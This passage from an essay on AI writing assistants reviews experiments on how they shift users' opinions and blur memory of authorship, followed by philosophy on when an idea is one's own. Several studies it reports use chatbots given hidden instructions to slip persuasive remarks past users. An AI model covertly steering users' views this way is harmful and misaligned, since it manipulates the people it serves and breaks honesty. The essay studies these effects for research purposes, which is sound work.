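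The experiments so far don't show how much each of the last three explanations contributes. A better control group would watch a replay of someone else's session, with the same suggestions appearing at the same moments, but write nothing. If the watchers' opinions moved as far as the writers', self-persuasion would not be needed to explain the shift. Another group could receive suggestions that raise a topic without taking a side, such as "What about addiction?", to test the effect of topics alone.

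### Eight weeks of passing remarks

Co-writing experiments give people an assistant and tell them what to write about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent the first four weeks getting used to it.

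For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of these people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. It could add only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end 632 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

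| | Eight weeks of passing remarks | One openly persuasive conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The 1-point change could easily be zero, since the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The first row, which combines three questions, gives slightly better evidence that the remarks had any effect.

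One reason for the weak result is that the remarks seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. If the instruction affected only the people who received an argument for the assigned side, we can estimate the effect on them by dividing the average effect by the share of people reached:

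0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. More remarks didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. Velez and colleagues suspect that a brief mention in a conversation about something else persuades only weakly. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

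This result is compatible with the co-writing results because the two situations differ in how much they engage people with the topic. A person drafting a post about social media thinks about that subject for several minutes, sees a suggestion at nearly every pause, and has to take some position in the text. A person asking a chatbot about a household budget reads two sentences about basic income on the way to the answer and writes nothing about it. Under any of the explanations above, the effect should be smaller for the second person, who isn't arguing for anything, gets one short argument and doesn't go on thinking about the topic.

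A pilot study on the same platform supports this reading, as it found that a chatbot's hidden slant can move opinions when people spend time on the subject. For about a week, the chatbot had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and the researchers paid people to discuss social media with it. Opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations between the two versions, close to the 0.2 in the co-writing experiment on social media, though the survey questions and the comparison group were different.

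The pilot and the open conversation also weaken the case that self-persuasion is necessary. Neither asked people to write for the assistant's side, and the open conversation changed opinions more than co-writing changed opinions of social media. Opinions on basic income may be easier to change, because few Americans have given it much thought. But if a few minutes of argument can change opinions this much, part of co-writing's effect may be ordinary persuasion.

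For the resident, the eight-week study is mainly evidence about how often a slant can have an effect. Most people rarely discuss any given policy with an assistant, so a slant on that policy seldom has a chance to influence them. But the resident has already brought up the empty shops. The vacancy tax might be only one line among ten in the plan, and the study's result suggests that one line would not do much by itself. The tax will get much more attention if the resident then spends an hour with the assistant turning the plan into a proposal.

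### How long the shift lasts

The co-writing experiments measured opinions in the same session as the writing, so they can't show whether anyone still held the new view the next day. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the effect of the remarks was so small. So we also don't know whether the 21-point shift lasted.

Their pilot does include later measurements. The gap of 0.17 standard deviations had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks after the first survey. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for most of the following weeks, and nine weeks after the hidden instructions ended it was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers did not preregister the pilot, and only some participants answered each survey, but it is still one of the few records of how such an effect fades.

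One change lasted longer than the others. For about two months, people who had talked to the favourable chatbot remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. People's impression of the evidence may outlast a general change in how they feel about a topic. If so, the resident might forget why the vacancy tax seemed attractive but still remember, rightly or wrongly, that "experts recommend it".

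A claim can have a lasting effect through people's actions as well as their memory. People who act on a view soon after forming it, by posting an essay or submitting a plan to the council, may still face the consequences after the view has faded.

### Ordinary assistants

All the assistants in this section had instructions to take a side, and Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant to explore what such models *could* do. Their figures therefore don't estimate what happens whenever someone accepts help with an e-mail.

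Ordinary assistants aren't neutral. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the choice of model significantly affected the ideological framing of answers to everyday political questions. It also found that a model's slant could vary by topic, so a model that is liberal overall might be conservative about climate change. If slant varies this way, it will push users left on some issues and right on others, and a test for an overall shift could miss these effects.

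GPT-3's suggestions kept shifting toward the writer's opinion until the researchers added the second hidden instruction. Without that instruction, an ordinary assistant would probably give someone with a firm opinion suggestions that support it, and the main risk would be ending up with a more confident version of the same opinion. This fits the finding by Röttger and colleagues that models made people sound more extreme.

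When a user has expressed no opinion, the model has none to follow, so its own tendencies matter more. If it tends to suggest grants whenever someone writes about empty shops, it could influence users somewhat as an opinionated assistant would, even though nobody gave it an opinion. To test this, researchers would need to have people write about matters on which they are undecided, some with an unmodified assistant and some alone. Because nobody would have set the assistant to favour a particular view, the researchers would first have to record what it tends to suggest, then check whether its users come to favour those things more often than the people who wrote alone.

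## Whether people remember which part was theirs

If the resident later claims the assistant's proposal of grants for local founders as their own, they could be lying. They could equally be making an honest mistake, because people can remember an idea without remembering where it came from.

### How people work out where an idea came from

Psychologists distinguish *item memory*, which is remembering that you have come across something, from *source memory*, which is remembering where, when or how you did. You can be certain you have heard a joke before but have no idea who told it.

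In 1993 the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay proposed the *source monitoring framework*, now the leading account of source memory. According to the framework, people infer where a memory came from by what the memory is like. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence they use: sights and sounds, the time and place, the feelings involved, and traces of the mental effort of producing the idea. For example, an idea was probably a colleague's if you remember the colleague's voice, and probably yours if you remember crossing out three versions. When a memory contains too little of this evidence, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind.

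An assistant makes these inferences harder. Its text appears on the same screen as the user's, on the same subject and often in the same minute. The text is also fluent, and when something is easy to process, people tend to take that as a sign that they produced it.

People generally recognize things they produced better than things they only read or heard. But when their own material closely resembles someone else's, producing it can make them worse at telling the two apart.

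### Claiming an idea after improving it

In *unconscious plagiarism*, also called cryptomnesia, a person presents someone else's idea as their own without remembering having encountered it before. The review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) gives source monitoring as the most plausible explanation.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised the usual test in 1989. People in a group take turns suggesting answers to a problem. Later, each person tries to recall only their own answers, and then to think of answers nobody has given. Brown and Murphy found that people repeated other people's answers in both tasks more often than chance would explain.

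The psychologists Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect investigated whether what people do with an idea after hearing it affects their memory of whose it was. *The effects of idea elaboration on unconscious plagiarism* (Stark, 2005) describes one of their tasks, which was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. For example, one person might suggest using a brick as a doorstop, and another might improve on this by covering the brick in felt. In the experiments in *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead), people imagined and rated a quarter of the group's ideas, thought of improvements to another quarter, and heard a third quarter again. The rest were used for comparison.

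In Perfect and Stark's *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, people who had improved someone else's idea were more likely to claim it when they later tried to recall their own ideas. Imagining the idea did not have this effect. Perfect and Stark describe the rate of such claims after improvement as "dramatically higher" than after imagining the idea or hearing it again.

People trying to recall as many ideas as they can may not think hard about whose they were. Stark and Perfect therefore ran another experiment, published in 2007, that asked participants directly where the ideas came from. According to the summary in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, people still claimed others' ideas as their own after improving them, and imagining an idea still had no such effect.

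One explanation, from source monitoring, is that improving an idea takes much the same kind of thinking as having one, so it leaves similar traces in memory. Perfect and Stark tested whether people claim improved ideas because the work makes the ideas more personally relevant, and concluded that this was not the reason. In *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, Perfect, Field and Jones (2009) found that the effect of improving an idea was separate from the effect of its source's credibility. So people may claim an idea they have worked on even if they don't think highly of its source.

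Users often improve an assistant's ideas. Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed adapted the suggestions they had accepted. The resident would do the same by turning "grants for local founders" into a speech about the baker who couldn't afford the old bank building. But Stark and Perfect's participants were improving other people's ideas, and a chatbot might be easier to remember as a source because it is so unlike a person.

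### A week after working with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested memory for a chatbot's contributions with 184 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The experiment had three steps:

1. Each person worked on eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas of one to three words for each. They used a chatbot for one problem, worked alone on the next, and so on.
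2. They wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between using the chatbot and working alone.
3. About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones, and said which they remembered working on. For each of these, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", answered the same question about the sentence, and rated their confidence in both answers.

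The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 mini. When people used it, they could only paste its text and delete parts of it, so the wording of a "chatbot idea" came from the chatbot. At the start of the second session, only 18 people guessed that it would test their memory.

The same people worked in all four combinations:

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
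| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words were right less than half the time when deciding whose idea it was.

Using the chatbot also made people less likely to recognize their work at all. They recognized about 98 percent of the solutions they had produced alone, compared with 88 percent when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence. When shown sentences they had never seen about one of their eight problems, they said they had worked on them 39 percent of the time, even though each sentence contained a distinctive name, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp".

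### Which way the errors go

Participants could name only themselves or the chatbot as the source, so when they were wrong, they either claimed the chatbot's contribution or credited the chatbot with their own. When people had written the sentence themselves, they claimed the chatbot's idea about 62 percent of the time, which resembles what Stark and Perfect found with improved ideas. When the chatbot had written the sentence, people credited it with their own idea 36 percent of the time.

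Rearranging the figures shows how much the sentence mattered. This table gives the share of ideas that people said they had come up with "with AI support":

| | Participant wrote the sentence | Chatbot wrote the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant's idea | 7.6% | 36.0% |
| Chatbot's idea | 37.7% | 79.3% |

Changing who had the idea raises the share by 30 points in the first column and 43 in the second. Changing who wrote the sentence raises it by 28 points in the first row and 42 in the second. People were asked only about the idea, but their answers depended almost as much on who had written the sentence as on who had the idea.

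The test itself may be partly responsible. It showed people the sentences but not the original ideas, so they had to work back to the idea from the wording. When Zindulka and colleagues asked about strategies, 58 percent of participants mentioned the style of the writing, including whether the English was British or American. Someone who recognizes a chatbot's style may assume that the idea was the chatbot's too, even when the chatbot only put that person's idea into words.

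It could also explain why people did better when they used the chatbot for both steps than when they used it for only one. Zindulka and colleagues recommend consistent workflows because of this result. But people who guessed an idea's source from the style of the sentence would show the same advantage without remembering any better, so these figures aren't enough to support the recommendation.

Doing something about the empty shops was the resident's own idea, but the plan expresses it in the assistant's words, so the resident may later give the assistant too much credit for it. The grants were the assistant's idea, and the resident will probably remember that while rereading the plan in the assistant's words. But if they write a speech about the grants in their own words, they may later remember the grants as their own idea. People in the experiment were wrong most often about ideas that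 came from the assistant but that they had put into their own words.

The resident might do better than the participants, who switched back and forth over 40 short ideas about problems someone else had chosen. The resident has one plan and cares about the subject, but may have to remember where the plan came from for much longer than a week.

Some answers scored as wrong were reasonable. "With AI support" could mean pasting the first item from a list or trying several prompts before finding something useful. One participant's idea for dividing up a group essay was "each writes a paragraph". The chatbot's sentence added that this would keep contributions equal and produce a cohesive essay. A week later the participant would have seen only this fuller version, and could fairly say that the idea in it had some AI support. Another participant took the chatbot's phrase "Resilient Infrastructure"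 and wrote about buildings, roads and utilities that could withstand floods and heatwaves, and could fairly say that much of the thinking was their own. Asking about each claim in a sentence separately would have shown more accurately what people remembered.

### Separating memory from guessing

People who have forgotten a source can still guess it correctly. To estimate how often this happened, Zindulka and colleagues used a *multinomial processing tree*, a model that treats each answer as the result of several steps and gives each step a probability:

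- *d* is the probability that a person recognizes a solution they worked on.
- *s* is the probability that they remember its source, if they recognize it.
- *g* is the probability that they guess "with AI support", if they have forgotten the source.
- *f* is the probability that they claim to remember a sentence they have never seen.

A person can correctly identify a chatbot's idea by remembering its source or by forgetting it and guessing well:

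P(correct, chatbot's idea) = *d* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*]

For the person's own idea, the lucky guess is "on my own":

P(correct, own idea) = *d* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *g*)]

The researchers chose the probabilities that best fitted the answers, separately for ideas and sentences:

| | Ideas | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing the solution (*d*) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Remembering the source (*s*) | 0.39 | 0.62 |
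| Guessing "with AI support" (*g*) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Falsely recognizing a new sentence (*f*) | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On these estimates, people remembered the source of only about two in five of the ideas they recognized. When they recognized a chatbot's idea, their chance of naming its source correctly was 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43, or about 0.65, so lucky guesses made up about 40 percent of the correct answers. When people had forgotten the source, they tended to guess that the idea was their own and that the chatbot had written the sentence. This guess flatters them, but it also fairly describes the way many people use assistants.

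Zindulka and colleagues acknowledge that participants could see the sentences during the test but had to reconstruct the ideas. The difference between 0.39 and 0.62 therefore doesn't show that people are generally worse at remembering where ideas came from than where sentences came from.

Zindulka and colleagues also say that the model validates the differences between the four combinations. It can't, because it uses the same probabilities regardless of who supplied the idea or wrote the sentence. It estimates how much people remembered on average, not whether the chatbot made them remember less. The researchers had first tried to model ideas and sentences together, but that version couldn't reproduce the close relationship between the two sets of answers. We would expect such a relationship if people were inferring the source of the idea from the sentence.

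At the end, people estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. Their estimates were 12 percent too high for ideas and 6 percent too high for sentences. These figures may exaggerate their overconfidence, because when people didn't recognize a solution, and so gave no source for it, the score still counted it as an error.

The confidence ratings for individual answers are more worrying. People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words were usually wrong about its source, yet they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. If the resident has been rewriting the assistant's proposals, feeling sure that an idea was their own is weak evidence that it was.

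### Knowing the source and not naming it

People can also fail to credit the assistant even when they know what it did. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each publish on a website four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. They could change up to 30 words of one of these, chose another from a set of three, and had to accept the last unchanged.

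When Draxler and colleagues asked who each text should belong to, people tended to say that the three GPT-3 postcards belonged to the AI. But only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI in the website's blank author field for any of these postcards. Draxler and colleagues call this the *AI ghostwriter effect*. Forgetting probably doesn't explain it, because people filled in the field soon after getting the text.

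Half of the participants used a version of GPT-3 with extra training on their own writing, and the other half only thought they did. The extra training made no detectable difference to whom participants felt the text belonged to. With 15 people in each half, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

In a second experiment, 96 people each received two finished postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. They chose the authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". This time 71 people credited the AI, and 79 credited Sasha. The list probably explains much of the increase in credit for the AI, because it reminded people that they could name the AI and gave them a word for it, but comparing the two postcards may also have made them think more about credit. People felt slightly more ownership of the text when they thought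 an AI had written it, although all the postcards came from the same collection of GPT-3 texts. How much people feel a text is theirs therefore depends partly on who they think helped them.

Some participants compared the AI to a word processor, which nobody credits. One said it "is really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Others worried that the recipient would think they hadn't made an effort. Leaving out the AI isn't always deceptive, because people generally take the person who signed a postcard to be its author. They might expect more openness about a plan for spending the council's money.

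A list of possible authors can prompt people to credit the assistant if they remember its contribution, but it won't help those who have forgotten it. If the resident had come to think of the grants as their own idea, they would tick only their own name unless they checked a record of who wrote what.

### Quoting and owning an essay

The best-known study of how people remember and feel about what they wrote with an assistant is Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people from universities in the Boston area to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Participants wrote one essay in each of three sessions, with 20 minutes for each, while a headset recorded their brain activity. After each session, an interviewer asked them to quote a sentence from their essay and say how much of it was theirs. These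 are the numbers out of 18 people in each group:

| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave no correct quotation, session 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Gave no correct quotation, session 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gave no correct quotation, session 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Said the essay was fully theirs, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Said the essay was fully theirs, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Said the essay was fully theirs, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

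The first row shows a large difference, but most of it disappeared in the next session, when people knew the question was coming. ChatGPT users could evidently remember a sentence if they had a reason to. In the first session they may have paid less attention to the wording, as people do with a text they have read and approved.

Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and those who had written alone used ChatGPT. Only one of the nine now using ChatGPT quoted their essay correctly, compared with seven of the nine now writing alone. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in their comment on the study that Kosmyna and colleagues later describe this result the other way round. Topic recall, however, did favour people who had started without ChatGPT. All nine of them recognized all three topics they had written about before, compared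 with three of the nine who had started with it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) treats the session as a limited sign that people remember more if they write alone first, and with nine people in each group it can't be much more than that.

Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study would have needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also doubt that reciting one sentence is a good test of memory, since a person can forget their wording and still know what they argued. The interviewers asked people to summarize their main points, which would have been a better test, but Kosmyna and colleagues don't report the results. The search engine group quoted about as well as the group with no tools, so outside help did not by itself make people forget what they had written.

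The ownership figures are harder to interpret. The interviewers asked ChatGPT users how much of the essay was ChatGPT's and how much was theirs. Stanković and colleagues note that the answers may reflect what people actually contributed. Someone who pastes half an essay from ChatGPT and then says the other half is theirs has remembered the source correctly.

Two smaller pieces of evidence raise the same problem, because the students who had done more of the writing probably should have claimed more of it. In the pilot study *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), 62.5 percent of the students with limited access to a language model would have submitted the essay as their own work, compared with 25 percent of those with unlimited access, the rest of whom were unsure. *NIRVANA* (2026) found that students who led the writing felt more ownership than those who collaborated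 with the AI or had it generate the whole essay.

Participants in all of these studies answered questions about ownership soon after writing, when they could still remember what they had done. Researchers could ask them again a month later and compare both sets of answers with a log of the session to see whether their claims move further from what they contributed. If the errors follow the pattern in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, people would claim more over time when they had reworked the assistant's ideas, and less when the assistant had written up their own.

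## What makes an elaborated idea the user's own

Even if the resident had a perfect record of the session and knew that the grants for local founders came from the assistant, they could still wonder whether the grants had since become their own idea. Psychologists call the feeling that something is one's own *psychological ownership*, and according to *Vibe Interventions* (2026) it can come from controlling a thing, knowing it closely and putting effort into it. But this feeling won't settle the resident's question, because a person defending a swapped survey answer may have it too.

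People also disagree about what should make an idea feel like their own. In *TombWriter* (2026), five people wrote stories with an AI tool, and all claimed the stories as their own. One pointed to the creativity they had directly contributed, another to how closely the AI had kept to their vision. A writer with a simpler test asked, "If not for me, would this exist?" That test is too easy to pass. The plan for the empty shops wouldn't exist without the resident's one line, so by that test all ten of its claims would belong to the resident, including the vacancy tax they oppose.

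### Five criteria

Where an idea came from is a poor guide to whether a person stands for it. Most people judge ownership by origin, counting an idea as the user's own if they thought of it before meeting it anywhere else. This criterion explains who deserves credit for a discovery, but it would deny ownership to someone who reads John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech at twenty, argues with it for decades and finally goes to prison for it. It would also count a thought that crosses their mind on the bus as their own, even if they dismiss it at once.

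The *endorsement* criterion concerns the person's present attitude. An idea is the user's own if, on reflection, they want to hold it and want it to guide what they do. The criterion adapts Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory of free will, which distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. A *second-order volition* is wanting a particular desire to move you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt says the addict may call the craving "a force other than his own".

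The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out two standard objections to the view that endorsing a desire makes it one's own. The first is that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it only means acknowledging the desire, people can identify with desires that others forced on them, but if it means approving, people's faults don't count as their own. The second is that if a desire needs approval from a higher level, that approval seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Brainwashing is an even harder case for the view, as the philosopher Taylor Cyr explains, because a manipulator can implant the approval along with the desire.

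Alfred Mele's best-known example has two philosophers in it. Ann came to love hard work through her own reflection. Beth was easygoing until her dean secretly hired brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Both now endorse their values equally, and it is hard to believe that the values are equally their own. This is the motive for requiring an *acceptable history*. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that John Christman had proposed for desires. Applied to ideas, they come to this:

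1. The user did not resist the way the idea developed while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance.
3. The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Judging whether an idea is someone's own by its history works badly when they acquired it in a bad way but later found their own reasons for it. Suppose a teenager gives up meat because of a hoax about contamination, learns the truth ten years later, and stays vegetarian for reasons they have worked out since. They would have resisted the idea if they had seen how it reached them, yet it is plainly theirs now. According to *Beyond History*, Mele answers this problem by separating autonomy in developing an attitude from autonomy in continuing to hold it and in letting it influence behaviour.

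By the standard of *understanding*, an idea is the user's own if they can explain, defend and revise it without the assistant's help. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, worry about people who form beliefs through an AI system and cannot say in their own terms what they believe and why. But a barrister can explain and defend a client's story without believing it, and a patient can sincerely believe a vaccine works without being able to explain how.

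Under *robustness*, an idea is the user's own if they would have reached it even if the assistant had proposed something else, or if they would keep it even if the assistant now proposed a rival. An idea can meet one condition without the other. A chemist who builds a career on a remark overheard on a train might never have had the idea otherwise, but she would now keep it over any rival. Beth would also keep her implanted values, so keeping an idea is weak evidence by itself that the idea is one's own. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said that without the assistant "I probably would've given a different reason" for thinking social media harmful, so by their own account the reason they gave failed the first condition.

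Frankfurt and Christman wrote about desires. Their accounts apply fairly well to plans, since accepting a plan means wanting somebody to carry it out. They apply less well to factual beliefs, which should rest on evidence, because wanting to hold a belief is no reason to think it true.

### The same cases under each

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet. He asks a boy enslaved in Meno's household how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy confidently answers four feet, but that gives an area of sixteen. He tries three feet and gets nine. When he admits that he doesn't know, Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. It contains half of each small square, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8. The boy agrees that the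 diagonal is the side they were looking for.

Socrates insists that he taught the boy nothing and that the boy was recollecting what his soul already knew. Anyone who doesn't accept that theory will think the diagonal came from Socrates, who drew it. The boy's own contributions were two wrong answers. He could check every step by counting, and nothing was hidden from him, but he was enslaved by the man watching and was hardly free to leave. Socrates concedes that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that he will need to answer the same questions many times and in different ways before he has knowledge.

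Suppose a transport minister asks her speechwriter for something on cheaper buses, and the draft promises free travel for everyone under 18. She asks what it would cost, cuts a joke, gives the speech and spends a year defending the promise in parliament. Voters are right to hold her to that promise, even though she might have promised half fares for pensioners if a different speechwriter had proposed them.

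In the park survey by Hall and colleagues, the choice-blind person missed the swap and now sincerely defends letting the government monitor e-mail. This participant is using their own arguments to defend a conclusion that came from the experimenters.

The resident needs two columns, because the leases filled a gap in their idea and the tax contradicts a view they already held.

| | Boy: the diagonal | Minister: free travel | Swapped answer | Resident: leases | Resident: tax |
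| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | No | No | No | No | No |
| Endorsement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only at a glance |
| Acceptable history | Probably | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Understanding | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Not yet |
| Would have reached it | No | Perhaps not | No | Perhaps not | No |
| Would keep it | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | No |

Judging by origin gives the same result in every column, so it can't distinguish the minister from the participant whose answer was swapped. Endorsement and understanding together can't distinguish them either, since the participant also meets both criteria. Their histories can, because the minister knew whose proposal she was reading and looked into it, whereas the participant would have objected if they had seen the experimenter's sheet of glued paper.

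The boy would keep his answer because he can use geometry to test a different one. If Socrates proposed three feet again, the boy could count nine square feet and see that the answer was wrong. The resident can't test the lease terms this way. Six months and twelve months both look sensible, so whichever one the assistant had written would probably have looked right.

Informed endorsement, which means keeping an idea while knowing the assistant's part in it and the alternatives, combines parts of several criteria. Under this standard, the person whose answer was swapped would know about the swap and could object, which the trick prevented. The teenager's vegetarianism would still count as their own. The standard doesn't require that the user would have reached the idea alone, because hardly anyone would own any ideas under that requirement.

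Informed endorsement has two weaknesses. The resident could know all about the source of the six-month leases, prefer them to the alternatives, and still have no idea why six months is a good length. It also has the same problem as endorsement alone. If an hour of drafting has changed the resident's standards for judging proposals, telling them afterwards who wrote the tax won't restore the old standards. Informed endorsement is therefore most convincing when the user has some independent basis for judging, such as a view recorded earlier or knowledge of particular shop owners.

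### Does unnoticed elaboration undermine ownership?

The case for thinking so can be put like this:

1. An idea is a person's own only if they had a chance to refuse it.
2. They had a chance to refuse it only if they noticed that it went beyond what they meant.
3. When an elaboration goes unnoticed, the user does not notice this.
4. Therefore ideas that enter through unnoticed elaboration are not the user's own.

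Premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 2 is false because a person has to notice an idea to refuse it, but doesn't have to notice that it is new. The resident might wrongly think they had short leases in mind all along and still weigh short leases carefully against longer ones.

Premise 1 is too strong as well. People absorb their manners, and much of their sense of what a town centre is for, long before they can refuse them. Christman's conditions allow for this, because under them an idea is acceptable if the person *would not* have resisted it. That suggests the weaker premise that an idea is not a person's own if they would have rejected it on seeing how they acquired it and what it displaced.

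With that premise, the argument still covers the vacancy tax, which the resident would reject on remembering the unlucky owners, but no longer covers the leases. The user can't rebut the argument by saying they felt in control. Guingrich and colleagues similarly argue that a person can feel entirely autonomous while their belief depends on an AI system's framing, because the dependence lies in what caused the belief.

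The resident may have had no earlier preference between, for example, chains and independents. If nothing determines whether they would have resisted either, the weaker premise doesn't settle the case. They haven't lost an idea of their own or acquired one yet.

### Friends, books and editors

A natural reply is that people have always got their ideas partly from others. A friend suggests the leases, a book supplies the grants, and an editor rewrites the letter until it makes a better argument than its author had. We don't usually think this makes the idea any less the author's own. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* rejects the notion that autonomous people must create their values from nothing, since nobody could. They need only be able to assess their values critically.

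This defeats any argument that rests on influence alone, but not the narrower argument about the tax, because a friend who slipped a clause you oppose into a letter you were about to sign would also be doing something wrong. So the comparison with people has to be about *how* an assistant influences its users, and there are four possible differences.

The first is that one source serves many people. Guingrich and colleagues note that most users of language models rely on a few products, so one update could shift a whole population's beliefs in the same direction. Switching products may not help much, since Abdulhai and colleagues review research finding that writing converges even when the models come from different companies. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns of a "monoculture of advice". *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*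 (2025) describes a loop in which people absorb the patterns that models already tend to produce and pass them on in their own speech and writing.

The number of other people who hold the same idea doesn't change the resident's relation to it. A national curriculum or a bestseller also reaches millions, and pupils can still own what they learn at school. But when many people get an idea from the same source, it can be harder for the resident to check. If the resident asks three neighbours about short leases, and all three got their opinions from the same assistant, their agreement will seem independent when it isn't. Friends have quirks and prejudices too, but these usually differ from one friend to another.

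Speed matters less than it might seem to. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that print changed opinion over generations, while language models are doing so over months or years. For one user, speed matters if it leaves no time to reflect, which could breach Christman's condition about factors that inhibit reflection. A sentence that appears while a writer is still thinking leaves little time to reflect, but the resident can take as long as they like over a one-page plan.

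Users may also find it harder to see a second party behind a model's text. When a friend recommends independent shops, the resident can remember that the friend owns one, ask how she came to think so, and discount her advice accordingly. Guingrich and colleagues contrast this kind of testimony with a model's output, which puts together a new framing rather than passing on a belief that somebody holds. People may then look for authority in the prose. One participant in Bhat and colleagues' study thought the suggestions sounded like somebody "learned or knowledgeable in the topic" and said this was why they had started to believe the suggestions.

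The resident is less likely to forget a long session with an assistant, whose name is at the top of the screen, than a headline half read at a bus stop. But the assistant has no stake in getting credit. If the resident claims a friend's idea at the council meeting, the friend can object, and people who were in the pub can back her up. An assistant's contribution usually has no witnesses. People also seem less inclined to credit an AI in the first place. *AnchoredAI* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which users recognized what an AI had contributed to their writing but consistently gave it less credit than they gave human collaborators.

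The most important difference is probably that the assistant's plan arrives in finished form. A friend says "maybe six months, or a year, I don't know", and an editor's changes appear in a different colour, but the plan just has six months in it. Nothing on the page marks this as one option among several, or shows that claim 3 was a guess while claim 2 came from the resident. As a participant told Bhat and colleagues, "suggestions are more like a default", and people keep defaults unless they have a reason to change them. Books also don't show the choices their authors made, but a book isn't presented as the reader's own plan, ready to sign.

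The same is true when a person elaborates the idea. A speechwriter who hands over a clean draft without comment hides as many choices as an assistant that does the same, while an assistant that lists its guesses hides fewer than most editors do. An experiment could separate the effect of who makes the proposals from the effect of how they are presented by having both a person and an assistant deliver the same proposals, sometimes as loose suggestions and sometimes as a finished plan.

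### Ideas people could not have put into words

An assistant can also help people own ideas they would otherwise have lost. Some of Kleist's tongue-tied guests had a clear thought but no words for it. A good draft would have let them examine the thought, defend it and notice its faults, and so understand it better than before.

In *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Christman (2025) discusses "scaffolding", a concept drawn from social models of disability, on which a person's autonomy can depend on supports around them, including technology. A communication aid for someone who cannot speak is a clear example. *I, Robot?* (2025) explores an aid whose language model was trained on the user's own past communication. It also cites a warning that such models can blur authorship and remove the chance for people to work out what they mean together with the person they are talking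 to. Finishing a sentence helps a user who already knows how it ends, but if they don't know, the aid may be deciding what they say, and the listener can't tell which happened from the sentence alone.

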